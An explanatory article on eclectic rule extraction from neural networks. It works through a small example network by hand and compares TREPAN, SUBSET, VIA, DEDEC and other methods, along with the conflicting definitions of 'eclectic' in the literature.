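# Eclectic rule extraction: combining a neural network's architecture and weights with symbolic learning

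## Trained networks, rules and the means of getting one from the other

Rule extraction produces symbolic rules that describe how a trained neural network classifies its inputs. The rules usually take the form "if these conditions hold, then the input belongs to this class". The methods differ mainly in how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods use only its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods find rules for the individual units inside the network and then combine them. Eclectic methods use knowledge of the network's architecture and weights to help a symbolic learning algorithm produce the rules.

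*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first method to 1988. Most of the early work was done in the 1990s. Interest then fell, but it has returned in recent years along with a wider concern about interpretability.

People wanted rules in the 1990s because networks often predicted well, but no one could understand how. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added that it is hard to trust a network on a real problem without understanding its decisions, and nearly impossible to transfer what it has learned to another kind of system.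 Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, also hoped that extraction might reveal regularities in the data that a network had learned but no expert had noticed.

Craven argued that on some problems networks generalise better than readable models trained directly on the data, and that these are the problems where rule extraction is worth the effort.

### A network small enough to check by hand

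A feedforward network consists of units arranged in layers. The input units hold the features of a case. Every later unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its activation. Units between input and output are called hidden units. A common activation function is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, like a softened on-off switch. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the correct answers on a set of examples.

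Take a network with four binary inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = σ(6x1 + 6x2 + 0.5x4 − 9)

h2 = σ(8x3 − 0.5x4 − 4)

y = σ(8h1 + 8h2 − 4)

The network classifies a case as "yes" when y is above 0.5. This table covers all 16 cases that the four inputs allow. The activations are for x4 = 0; setting x4 to 1 changes the output by less than 0.01.

| x1 and x2 | x3 | Cases | h1 | h2 | y | Class |
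|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.000 | yes |
| both 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.018 | 0.977 | yes |
| one is 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.982 | 0.986 | yes |
| one is 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.030 | no |
| both 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.979 | yes |
| both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.021 | no |

So the network computes "(x1 and x2) or x3", which is true for 10 of the 16 cases, and x4 does not matter. A reader can work this out from the weights with a little arithmetic. According to Craven, real networks are harder to interpret this way because they have hundreds or thousands of weights, the effect of one input can depend on the values of others, and a meaningful feature is often spread over many hidden units, each of which also takes part in other features.

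### Rules, and an algorithm that learns them

A propositional rule joins simple conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The conditions in its if-part are its antecedents. The rules "if x1 and x2, then yes" and "if x3, then yes", with "no" for everything else, describe the example network completely. An M-of-N rule is a compact alternative that holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold. For example, "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" replaces three conjunctions, and the number replaced grows quickly with N.

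A rule learner produces rules from labelled examples. The one that recurs most in this literature is C4.5, which grows a decision tree. Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, describes the procedure. If all the cases in a set D belong to one class, the tree for D is a leaf with that class. Otherwise the algorithm picks a test, divides D by the outcome, and repeats the procedure on each part. To pick the test it first measures how uncertain the class of a case in D is:

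Info(D) = −Σ p(D, j) log₂ p(D, j)

where p(D, j) is the proportion of cases in D that belong to class j. The gain of a test is Info(D) minus the average Info of the parts, weighted by their size. Gain on its own favours tests with many outcomes, so C4.5 divides it by the "split information", which is the same entropy formula applied to the sizes of the parts. Among tests of at least average gain, it takes the one with the highest ratio.

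C4.5 takes the 16 cases as input, with the network's classes as labels. Ten are "yes" and six are "no", so Info(D) is 0.954 bits. Splitting on x3 puts eight "yes" cases on one side and two "yes" and six "no" on the other, a gain of 0.549 bits. Splitting on x1 or x2 gains 0.049 bits, and splitting on x4 gains nothing because both halves have the same mix of classes as the whole. Each of these splits halves the data, so the split information is always 1 and the gain ratio equals the gain. C4.5 therefore tests x3 first. Where x3 is 0 it tests x1 (x2 would do equally well), and where x1 is 1 it tests x2. The tree has three tests and four leaves.

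Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule whose antecedents are the test outcomes along the path. The two "yes" paths give "if x3, then yes" and "if not x3 and x1 and x2, then yes". The "not x3" in the second rule is unnecessary and appears only because the tree tests x3 first. Rules read off a tree often contain unnecessary conditions like this.

For a numeric feature, C4.5 sorts the values that occur in the data and considers a threshold midway between each neighbouring pair, so it can also split on values such as a hidden unit's activation. After growing a tree, it prunes the tree by substituting leaves for subtrees that add little to predictive accuracy.

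### Querying the network from outside

The exercise above was a crude pedagogical extraction, since it used the network only to label cases. It worked because all 16 cases could be listed. With 57 features, or with numeric ones, the possible cases cannot all be listed, so an extraction method needs a way to choose which to label.

TREPAN is the best-known pedagogical method. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem with the unusual advantage that the trained network can serve as an oracle, labelling any input the rule learner submits. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's own classifications, then grows a tree much as C4.5 does. C4.5 runs short of data at the lower nodes because each split divides what is left, whereas TREPAN generates additional cases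 there. For example, if only one training example has x3 = 0 and x1 = 1, TREPAN fixes those two values, draws x2 and x4 at random according to how often each value occurs in the training data, and has the network label the result. In Craven's 1996 experiments, it gathered at least 10,000 cases in this way before choosing any test.

The order of growth also differs. TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

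reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. After the first split in the example, the branch with x3 = 1 is perfect and scores 0. The other branch receives half the cases, and labelling it "no" is right for three quarters of them, so it scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Because the most valuable splits come first, a user can cap the size of the tree and still get a reasonable approximation.

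TREPAN uses M-of-N expressions as tests. To build each one, it starts from the best single test and tries adding conditions, with or without raising M. In the example, no M-of-N test at the root has higher information gain, the measure Craven used in 1996, than x3 alone. At the next node, the search starts from x1, adds x2 and raises M to 2. The resulting test, "2 of {x1, x2}", separates the classes perfectly. The finished tree has two tests, one fewer than C4.5's.

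TREPAN makes a node a leaf once there are enough cases to conclude, at a chosen confidence level, that the node covers a single class. If every case so far has the same class, the number needed is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the impurity the user will tolerate and z depends on the confidence level. For 5% impurity and 95% confidence, 52 cases are needed.

TREPAN's weak point is the cases it invents. It draws each feature separately, ignoring the dependencies between features, so it may query the network about combinations that never occur in reality. Craven partly remedied this by re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes, from the training examples that reach them, whenever a statistical test showed a significant difference.

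### Searching the weights of each unit

SUBSET, which Towell and Shavlik implemented mainly as a baseline for their own method, goes through the network one unit at a time. It belongs to the same family as the KT algorithm from Fu's *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991). These methods assume that every hidden and output unit has an activation near 1 (on) or near 0 (off). They can then treat each unit as a yes-or-no condition and search for the sets of incoming connections whose weights are enough to switch it on.

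Unit h1 activates when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 9. The weights are 6 for x1, 6 for x2 and 0.5 for the third input, so no single input is enough. Together, x1 and x2 give 12, which exceeds the threshold, while either of them with the third input gives only 6.5. All three inputs together also exceed the threshold, but the algorithm discards that combination because the pair already covers it. The resulting rule is "if x1 and x2, then h1".

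For h2 the threshold is 4, and x3 alone supplies 8. SUBSET then checks whether inputs with negative weights could switch the unit off. That would take more than 4, and x4 can subtract only 0.5, so the rule is "if x3, then h2". For the output, either hidden unit supplies 8 against a threshold of 4, which gives "if h1, then yes" and "if h2, then yes". The last step replaces each hidden unit named in a rule with the rules that describe it, until only inputs remain. The resulting rules, "if x1 and x2, then yes" and "if x3, then yes", describe exactly the function the network computes.

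The search is computationally demanding because a unit with n inputs has 2^n subsets of connections. That is 16 for n = 4, but Towell and Shavlik's network for recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene) had 228 input units, and a unit connected to all of them would have about 4 × 10^68. Searching unit by unit still leaves fewer candidates than searching for rules over the whole network. Craven points out that the sign of a weight determines whether an input can appear plainly or only negated in a unit's rules, whereas a search over the whole network has to allow each input to be present, negated or absent, which makes 3^n candidates. To shorten the search in practice, Saito and Nakano limited the number of antecedents, and Towell and Shavlik limited the number of subsets per unit.

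Ordering the weights from largest to smallest saves more work, because if the largest weight can't activate the unit on its own, no other single weight can. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) presents a network layer built to allow this kind of search. With binary inputs and only positive weights, a unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 and bias −2.5 translates directly into "x1 or (x2 and x3)".

SUBSET's on-or-off assumption is a greater concern than the computation it requires. If the output threshold of the example network is raised from 4 to 7.8, SUBSET returns the same rules, because 8 still exceeds 7.8. But h1 never quite reaches 1. For the case x1 = x2 = 1 with x3 = x4 = 0, the output unit receives 8 × 0.953 + 8 × 0.018, or about 7.76, so the network classifies the case as "no" while the rules classify it as "yes". How often this happens in practice depends on the network. *Interpretation of Artificial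 Neural Networks*, an early account of SUBSET, reports that the assumption held in knowledge-based networks, whose starting weights come from hand-written rules. Craven found that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate values.

Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, groups connections of similar weight, gives each group its average weight, drops the groups that make no difference, and writes one M-of-N rule per unit. In h1, the two weights of 6 would form a group and the 0.5 would drop out, leaving "2 of {x1, x2}". On the promoter data and a second DNA problem, splice junctions, MofN's rules agreed with the network on 99% and 93% of the training examples, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET's rules.

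### Judging the rules

Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rules, or the network, give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, expresses accuracy as one minus the probability of disagreement with the truth, and fidelity as one minus the probability that the rules disagree with the network.

Both measures depend on which cases are counted. The single rule "if x3, then yes" agrees with the example network on 14 of the 16 cases, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all cases are equally common. If half of all real cases had x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, where the rule and the network disagree, its fidelity would be at most 50%. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore defines fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution of inputs, and notes that measuring it requires the model's predictions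 but not access to its internals. Measuring fidelity doesn't require true labels either.

Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other. Write F for fidelity, and A_N and A_R for the accuracies of the network and the rules on the same cases. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference:

A_N − A_R = P(network right, rules wrong) − P(rules right, network wrong)

Both terms on the right count only cases where the two disagree, and all the disagreements together make up a share 1 − F. Neither term can be larger than that, so

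|A_N − A_R| ≤ 1 − F

If rules have 95% fidelity, their accuracy is within five percentage points of the network's, above or below. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops the same idea for modern models. It uses the measured disagreement between two predictors to bound the gap between their true error rates, and the bound holds with a stated probability.

Craven's results for TREPAN on six problems show how wide a range the bound allows. All figures are percentages or percentage points on held-out test cases.

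| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Gap | 1 − fidelity | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 93.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 90.4 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 74.6 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 83.9 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 80.9 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.4 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 85.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 60.7 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 89.7 |

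The gap is always well inside the bound, because some of the disagreements fall on cases the network gets wrong. With two classes, rules that disagree with a mistaken network must be right. In Towell and Shavlik's promoter results, for example, SUBSET's rules matched the network on 90% of the training examples it classified correctly but on only 24% of those it got wrong. The last column of the table also supports Craven's case for extraction, since the trees TREPAN drew from the networks were more accurate on every problem than the trees C4.5 learned from the data, although the lead on promoters and voting was not statistically significant. Craven chose these problems because networks did well on them, so they are not representative of problems in general.

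Fidelity and accuracy can also conflict. When the network makes a mistake, rules that reproduce it lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou concludes that researchers had been mixing two aims, and that those who want a good readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while those who want to know how the network behaves should ignore accuracy. This seems right, and it matters for reading the experiments because many report only one of the two measures.

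Comprehensibility is how easily a person can read the rules. Researchers mostly measure it by counting rules and antecedents, but this is a rough proxy, and the choice of what to count can change which method seems more comprehensible. On the protein-coding problem, TREPAN's trees averaged 9 tests, compared with 153 for C4.5. On promoters, TREPAN's trees averaged about 12 tests and C4.5's 7, but TREPAN's tests named 105 feature values in all, compared with only 7 for C4.5. SUBSET did worse than either on promoters, with 322 rules and 1,582 antecedents. Towell and Shavlik had started from 14 rules from the biological literature.

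Portability is how many kinds of network and training procedure a method can handle unchanged. TREPAN needs only answers to queries. Craven ran it unchanged on single networks and on ensembles of twenty voting networks, and Craven and Shavlik note that it could also describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no units or weights. SUBSET needs units that switch cleanly between on and off, and access to every weight.

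## What makes an extraction method eclectic

The division into pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic methods comes from the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. Later writers call their scheme the ADT taxonomy, after the initials of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. It compares extraction methods on five criteria:

- the form of the rules, such as if-then rules, M-of-N rules or fuzzy rules (whose conditions are vague terms like "high" and "low")
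- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network
- the quality of the rules
- the computational complexity of the method
- portability

Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. A method is consistent if the rules it extracts from networks trained in different sessions classify new cases the same way. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, points out that researchers can measure consistency only when the procedure includes training the network.

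Golea proved in 1996 that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained feedforward network is hard in the worst case, as Diederich (2008) reports in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. The difficulty is in the task itself, so looking inside the network does not remove it. The result does not cover single-layer networks, but finding the best M-of-N rule is hard even for those.

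### The original wording

In *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, Al Iqbal (2011) calls translucency the most important of the five criteria because it defines a method's whole approach. Translucency is a scale, with decompositional methods at one end and pedagogical methods at the other. Diederich, one of the taxonomy's three authors, writes that they proposed "eclectic" as a third label for methods with elements of both.

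The 1995 survey also contains a more specific definition, which Zilke quotes. Eclectic methods use "knowledge about the internal architecture and/or weight vectors" of the network "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". A method must therefore include a rule learner and supplement it with information from inside the network. The definition does not require an analysis of individual units or specify whether the rules must map inputs directly to outputs. Many later methods work from hidden activations, which the definition does not mention. Excluding them on a strict reading would be odd, because computing a hidden activation requires the architecture and the weights.

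Towell and Shavlik's MofN is eclectic under the loose description but not under the specific one. Zilke acknowledges that MofN mostly works unit by unit, but classifies it as eclectic because one step considers how much individual inputs matter to the output of the whole network, which makes it a mixture of approaches. It does not meet the specific definition because it derives its rules from the weights, without a rule learner.

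Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) revised the taxonomy in *Truth will come to light*, mainly by widening its scope. They showed that it still suited current methods for feedforward networks, then extended it to other kinds of network, such as recurrent networks (which feed some of their activations back in at the next step), and to forms of explanation other than rules. They also wanted to give a field of scattered empirical results a consistent theoretical basis. According to Zilke, they kept the five criteria, and Diederich, who draws on both papers, gives the same three categories. The revision therefore seems to have left the meaning of "eclectic" largely unchanged.

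Some surveys have no middle category. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that Craven's 1996 thesis divides methods into global and local, with eclectic methods counted as local, like decompositional ones. Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen classified methods only by whether they depend on the network's internals.

### Later definitions

Al Iqbal defines eclectic methods as those that analyse a network's individual units but obtain their rules by training a rule learner rather than by analysing weights. HERETIC, the algorithm in the same paper, does this by learning a decision tree for every unit and joining the trees by substitution.

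Al Iqbal gives DEDEC, by Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich, as an example of an earlier eclectic method, but it fits the definition less well. DEDEC first analyses the weights and architecture to find which outputs depend on which inputs, and then uses symbolic learning to find the rules. The definition appears to rule out the weight analysis in the first step, but presumably Al Iqbal meant only that the rules themselves should not come from the weights.

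El Mekkaoui and colleagues instead define an eclectic method as one that examines the units but extracts rules linking inputs directly to outputs. When they discuss decision trees and similar models, however, they describe eclectic methods as fitting such a model using some knowledge of the network's internals, which is close to the 1995 wording. Ables and colleagues (2024) describe a different arrangement, with a rule set for each hidden layer.

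These definitions can classify the same procedure differently, even for a very small network. The network from the previous section computes "(x1 and x2) or x3". Suppose someone runs all 16 cases through it, records the activations of h1 and h2, and has C4.5 learn the class from those two numbers. The tree first tests whether h2 is above about 0.5, and then whether h1 is. C4.5 next learns that h2 meets this condition when x3 is 1, and that h1 does when x1 and x2 are both 1. Substituting these rules into the tree gives the function the network computes. The procedure is eclectic by Al Iqbal's definition, since a rule learner produced every rule, but decompositional by El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definition, since the rules pass through the hidden units.

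Now suppose the same person notices that the weights on x4 are small, deletes that input, and gives C4.5 the other three inputs and the network's classifications. These rules link inputs to outputs directly, so El Mekkaoui and colleagues would count the procedure as eclectic. Al Iqbal probably would too, given the example of DEDEC. Both procedures arrive at the same function, so a reader who had only the finished rules could not tell which category the method belonged to.

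### Validity Interval Analysis

The hardest method to classify is Validity Interval Analysis (VIA), which Thrun introduced in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. A validity interval is a range within which a unit's activation must lie. VIA uses the network's weights to check whether the intervals in a set are compatible with each other.

Zilke describes how this check produces rules. The algorithm starts from a single example and widens the interval of one randomly chosen input. If VIA certifies that the network's classification stays the same throughout the wider interval, the algorithm keeps it. If not, it restores the old interval. It repeats this until the intervals are satisfactory and then writes them as a rule.

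A simplified version, which only carries the ranges forward from the inputs, is easy to follow by hand. The starting case is x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = x4 = 0, which the example network classifies as "yes". Each row of the table widens one more input to the whole range from 0 to 1.

| Input widened | Range of h1 | Range of h2 | Lowest possible y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x4 | 0.953 to 0.971 | 0.011 to 0.018 | 0.976 | keep |
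| x3 | 0.953 to 0.971 | 0.011 to 0.982 | 0.976 | keep |
| x2 | 0.047 to 0.971 | 0.011 to 0.982 | 0.028 | restore |
| x1 | 0.047 to 0.971 | 0.011 to 0.982 | 0.028 | restore |

At the end, x1 and x2 are still fixed at 1, and x3 and x4 can take any value. The rule is "if x1 and x2, then yes". It is guaranteed to match the network for every combination of x3 and x4, including fractional values, although the algorithm never queried the network about any of them. TREPAN cannot guarantee this because it relies only on the network's answers for the cases it samples.

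The simplified check never accepts a wrong rule, but it can reject a correct one. This can happen because the calculation assumes that h1 and h2 could both take their lowest values at once, which may be impossible in practice.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that the full method uses linear programming, which finds the extreme values of a weighted sum under linear constraints, to determine how far the constraints on the inputs propagate consistently through the network. Zilke says that VIA provides the foundation for provably correct rules, and that Thrun demonstrated it on a network for the exclusive-or function and on a robot arm with continuous inputs.

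Zilke, Al Iqbal and Hailesilassie (in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, 2016) all classify VIA as pedagogical. That label is hard to defend, because filling in the table above requires the weights, and Zilke's own description of pedagogical methods rules out using them. They probably chose it because VIA writes no rules for hidden units.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify VIA as eclectic, which follows from their own definition. Whether it meets the 1995 definition is less clear. VIA generalises from an example, as a rule learner would, but it accepts a rule based on a calculation on the weights rather than on the rule's fit to a set of labelled cases.

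### The disputed methods

FERNN runs C4.5 on the hidden activations, then uses the weights to describe the selected hidden units in terms of the inputs. ECLAIRE learns rules from whole hidden layers of a deep network. Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik call ECLAIRE "decompositional" in their paper's title, while Ables and colleagues call a similar algorithm eclectic.

The table shows how people have labelled the disputed methods and whether each one is eclectic when the definitions are applied literally.

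| Method | Labels in the literature | 1995 wording | Al Iqbal's definition | El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERETIC | eclectic (Al Iqbal) | yes | yes | no, it joins unit rules |
| ECLAIRE | decompositional (its inventors, El Mekkaoui and colleagues) | yes | partly, it works on layers | no, its rules pass through hidden layers |
| VIA | pedagogical (Zilke, Al Iqbal, Hailesilassie); eclectic (El Mekkaoui and colleagues) | doubtful | no, it trains no rule learner | yes |
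| FERNN | eclectic (Zilke); decompositional (Al Iqbal, Hailesilassie, El Mekkaoui and colleagues) | yes | partly, some conditions come from weights | no, its rules pass through hidden units |
| MofN | eclectic (Zilke); decompositional (Al Iqbal, El Mekkaoui and colleagues) | no | no | no |

No method has a clear "yes" in all three columns. MofN doesn't have one in any of them, so it can be called eclectic only in the loose sense of being a mixture.

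HERETIC is probably the most instructive row. The older CRED algorithm also uses C4.5 to learn trees for the output and hidden units, and joins them by substitution. Zilke, Hailesilassie, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues all call CRED decompositional. HERETIC does not appear in the 2023 review, but it would presumably have gone next to CRED.

The surveys also contradict each other on other methods. Hailesilassie lists RX as eclectic and DIFACONN-miner as decompositional, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues reverse the two labels. RX forms clusters of hidden activations and relates them to the inputs and outputs. DIFACONN-miner extracts rules while the network is still training.

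The 2023 review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues is also inconsistent. They describe both FERNN and another method, DIMLP, as combining linear inequalities with decision trees, yet they classify FERNN as decompositional and DIMLP as eclectic. They also classify ERENNR as eclectic, although it first learns rules between the hidden and output units and then replaces the hidden units with ranges of inputs. They classify ERENN MHL, which extends ERENNR to several hidden layers, as decompositional, even though the "E" stands for "eclectic". The details of the algorithms may justify these choices, but the review does not explain them.

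### How many eclectic methods there are

El Mekkaoui and colleagues report 81 distinct methods. Their tables have 82 rows, which they sort by technique as well as by translucency. The small mismatch is not surprising, since a few names, such as REFANN, take up more than one row. Counting the rows gives these totals:

| Technique | Pedagogical | Decompositional | Eclectic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
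| Search for candidate rules and test them | 10 | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| Fit a readable model, such as a decision tree | 11 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
| Measure how much each input matters | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Search for inputs that maximise an output | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Combine several techniques | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 35 | 23 | 82 |

By this count 28% of the methods are eclectic, almost as many as are pedagogical. That is surprising given Al Iqbal's remark that eclectic methods had received less attention than the other two kinds, but the total depends heavily on the broad definition. The four methods in the fourth row use the weights to write the network's output as one long formula, then find the inputs that maximise it with search algorithms modelled on ant colonies, immune systems and the like. They use the interior of the network, and their rules link inputs to outputs, but they pass nothing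 to a rule learner. The 1995 wording would exclude all four, and possibly VIA.

Causal Attributions, which estimates the average causal effect of each input on the output, is in doubt for a different reason. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as eclectic in their table but call it pedagogical in the text because it does not use the network's internals. They also say it is specific to neural networks, since it treats the network as a causal model. This conflicts with their earlier statement that pedagogical methods can always be used on any model. Following the text instead of the table would give 22 eclectic methods and 25 pedagogical ones.

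### Two questions instead of one scale

The definitions disagree largely because the term "translucency" covers both what a method takes from inside the network and how it obtains the rules. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also include what the rules connect, which is really about how the method assembles its results.

It seems better to stay close to the 1995 wording and call a method eclectic if its rule learner uses internal knowledge of the network and learns at least some of the rules from examples. The internal knowledge can be weights, architecture or hidden activations, but it must not be available by querying the network from outside.

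HERETIC, ECLAIRE, FERNN and DEDEC are all eclectic. TREPAN is not, because it uses no knowledge of the network's internals, and neither are SUBSET and MofN, because they have no rule learner.

This definition has two drawbacks. First, it overlaps with "decompositional", since HERETIC and CRED use a rule learner to find rules for individual units. The overlap seems acceptable because the two words describe different aspects of a method, but some algorithms that their inventors and most surveys would call decompositional count as eclectic here. Second, VIA fits none of the three categories. It is not pedagogical because it uses the weights, it is not decompositional because it writes no rules for individual units, and the case that it has a rule learner, which would make it eclectic, is weak.

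Tree regularisation is not eclectic on this definition, although El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as such. It changes the network's training so that a decision tree can describe the result more easily. The tree influences the network, but it is built without any knowledge of the network's interior.

The answers to the two questions sort the remaining methods into four groups:

| Internal knowledge | What the rule learner does with it | Examples |
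|---|---|---|
| Weights, or the connections left after pruning | learns only from the inputs that appear to matter | DEDEC, Re-RX |
| Activations of individual hidden units | learns rules involving those units, which the method then traces back to the inputs | HERETIC, CRED, FERNN |
| Activations of whole hidden layers | learns rules from each layer | ECLAIRE |
| Features the network has learned | writes the final rules in terms of those features | TreeView |

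El Mekkaoui and colleagues list TreeView as eclectic, although it would not meet their requirement of a direct link from inputs to outputs. TreeView explains a network's decisions through learned features instead of the original inputs.

The groups differ in how much the finished rules depend on the network's internals. DEDEC's rules mention only ordinary inputs, and a pedagogical method could in principle have found the same ones. To understand rules from TreeView, a reader has to know what the learned features in them represent.

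## Using the weights to choose which inputs the rule learner sees

The simplest way to use a network's internals is to select the useful inputs with them, then run an ordinary rule learner on those inputs alone. DEDEC and several related methods score each input from the weights. Re-RX prunes the network and keeps the inputs that remain.

### DEDEC

Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich described DEDEC, short for "decision detection", in a 1994 technical report, and Diederich, Tickle and Orlowski (1996), in *DEDEC*, presented it as a methodology for extracting rules. According to Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, the aim is to find the least information that distinguishes a case from the others as far as the network is concerned. The method has three steps:

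1. Rank the inputs by importance, using the weights.
2. Select clusters of cases in terms of the important inputs. DEDEC does this with the k-nearest-neighbour method, which groups a case with the k cases most similar to it.
3. Run a symbolic learner on those cases, giving it only the important inputs.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that the weight analysis looks for functional dependencies. The class depends functionally on a set of inputs if any two cases with the same values for those inputs have the same class. In the example network, which computes "(x1 and x2) or x3", the class depends functionally on x1, x2 and x3 together, and on no smaller set.

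Neither Duch nor El Mekkaoui and colleagues give DEDEC's ranking formula. A score that is easy to compute by hand is the causal index, which Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed in 1990. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds the products. With one hidden layer, the index of input i is

CI(i) = Σ w(i, j) v(j)

where w(i, j) is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, v(j) is the weight from hidden unit j to the output, and the sum runs over the hidden units. For the example network it gives:

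| Input | Path through h1 | Path through h2 | Causal index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 × 8 = 48 | none | 48 |
| x2 | 6 × 8 = 48 | none | 48 |
| x3 | none | 8 × 8 = 64 | 64 |
| x4 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | −0.5 × 8 = −4 | 0 |

So x4 drops out. Cases that differ only in x4 become identical, which leaves 8 cases instead of 16. Five of the eight are "yes", the same proportion as before, so C4.5 calculates the same gains and grows the same tree.

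Each binary input removed halves the number of possible cases. Removing one saves little work here, but going from 57 inputs to 10 would reduce the possible cases from about 1.4 × 10^17 to 1,024, few enough to list.

Dropping an input can also protect the rule learner from coincidences in a small sample. Suppose there are only these four training cases:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
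| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

If C4.5 is given all four inputs, it splits on x4, which happens to separate the classes perfectly. The resulting rule, "if x4, then yes", matches the network's output on only 8 of the 16 possible cases. Without x4, the best split is x3, with a gain of 0.311 bits compared with zero for x1 and x2. If C4.5 is allowed single-case leaves and doesn't prune, it then tests x1 and x2 and produces exactly the function the network computes.

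This sample is contrived, and TREPAN would avoid the same problem by having the network label more cases. Knowing the weights makes those extra queries unnecessary in this example. It is hard to say how much it helps on real data, because neither Duch nor El Mekkaoui and colleagues report any results for DEDEC.

### Functional dependencies found in the data

Geva, Wong and Orlowski (1997) came closest to testing DEDEC's idea in *Rule extraction from trained artificial neural network with functional dependency preprocessing*. They first looked for functional dependencies in the data, then applied RULEX, a decompositional method. RULEX needs a network in which, as Duch describes it, each hidden unit responds to its own region of the input space. Pairs of sigmoid functions form a "ridge" along each input, and a rule lists the ridges that must be active for a class.

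Geva and colleagues tested the preprocessing on benchmark data sets from the public UCI machine learning repository. They found that it could improve RULEX's performance and that the rules compared well in quality with those from C4.5. They also expected the preprocessing to reduce computation and produce fewer, simpler rules. They list as another advantage that it can reveal alternative solutions an extraction method would miss because of its biases.

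This supports the general idea of choosing inputs before extracting rules, but it provides little evidence for or against using the weights to choose them. The dependencies came from the data, and RULEX then extracted its rules from the network, which is the reverse of DEDEC's arrangement.

The difference matters because a dependency in the data may not hold in the network. In the four training cases above, x4 alone determines the class. So do x1 and x2 without x3, since the class is "yes" exactly when they are equal. Both dependencies hold in the sample but not in the network. Such alternative solutions are useful when the data cover the possible cases well, but misleading otherwise.

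### GLARE and BRAINNE

The sign of the causal index shows whether the output rises or falls with the input, and its size shows how strongly. El Mekkaoui and colleagues explain that an index like this can lead directly to rules such as "if x3 is large, then y is large". For the example network, that would produce one such rule each for x1, x2 and x3, but the rules would not show that x1 and x2 work only in combination, while x3 works alone. DEDEC's symbolic learner supplies that information.

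GLARE, which Gupta, Park and Lam published in 1999, ranks the inputs separately for each output class by the size of the weights. That seems sensible when the classes depend on different inputs, because a single list would have to include all of them. Hayashi (2016), in *Application of a rule extraction algorithm family based on the Re-RX algorithm*, notes that GLARE does not need to divide continuous inputs into ranges beforehand. The drawback is that the rules of such methods contain weighted sums of several inputs, which are harder to read than conditions on one input at a time.

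BRAINNE, by Sestito and Dillon, changes the network to find the important inputs. According to Duch, it adds the network's N outputs to its M inputs, retrains the network with all M + N inputs, and treats the original inputs whose weights change least as the most important.

Duch does not explain why a small change should mean that an input is important. Presumably an input that carries much the same information as the answer can keep its role after the answer becomes available. A possible weakness is that a network with the answer among its inputs can fit the data in many ways, so its final weights may depend on how the retraining started as well as on which inputs matter.

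The first version of BRAINNE handled only networks without a hidden layer. It trained them with Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. A later version added one hidden layer. Hybrid BRAINNE, by Bloomer, Dillon and Witten, first groups the inputs with a self-organising map, a network that clusters cases without using their labels, and then classifies them with an output layer. It finds rules at the level between the two parts and uses substitution to express them in terms of the inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore call the hybrid version decompositional, although they call the earlier versions eclectic.

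El Mekkaoui and colleagues also count GLARE and the causal index as eclectic because both use the weights. Neither their review nor Duch's overview mentions a rule learner in GLARE, BRAINNE or the causal index. Under the definition in the previous section, each would need one to count as eclectic.

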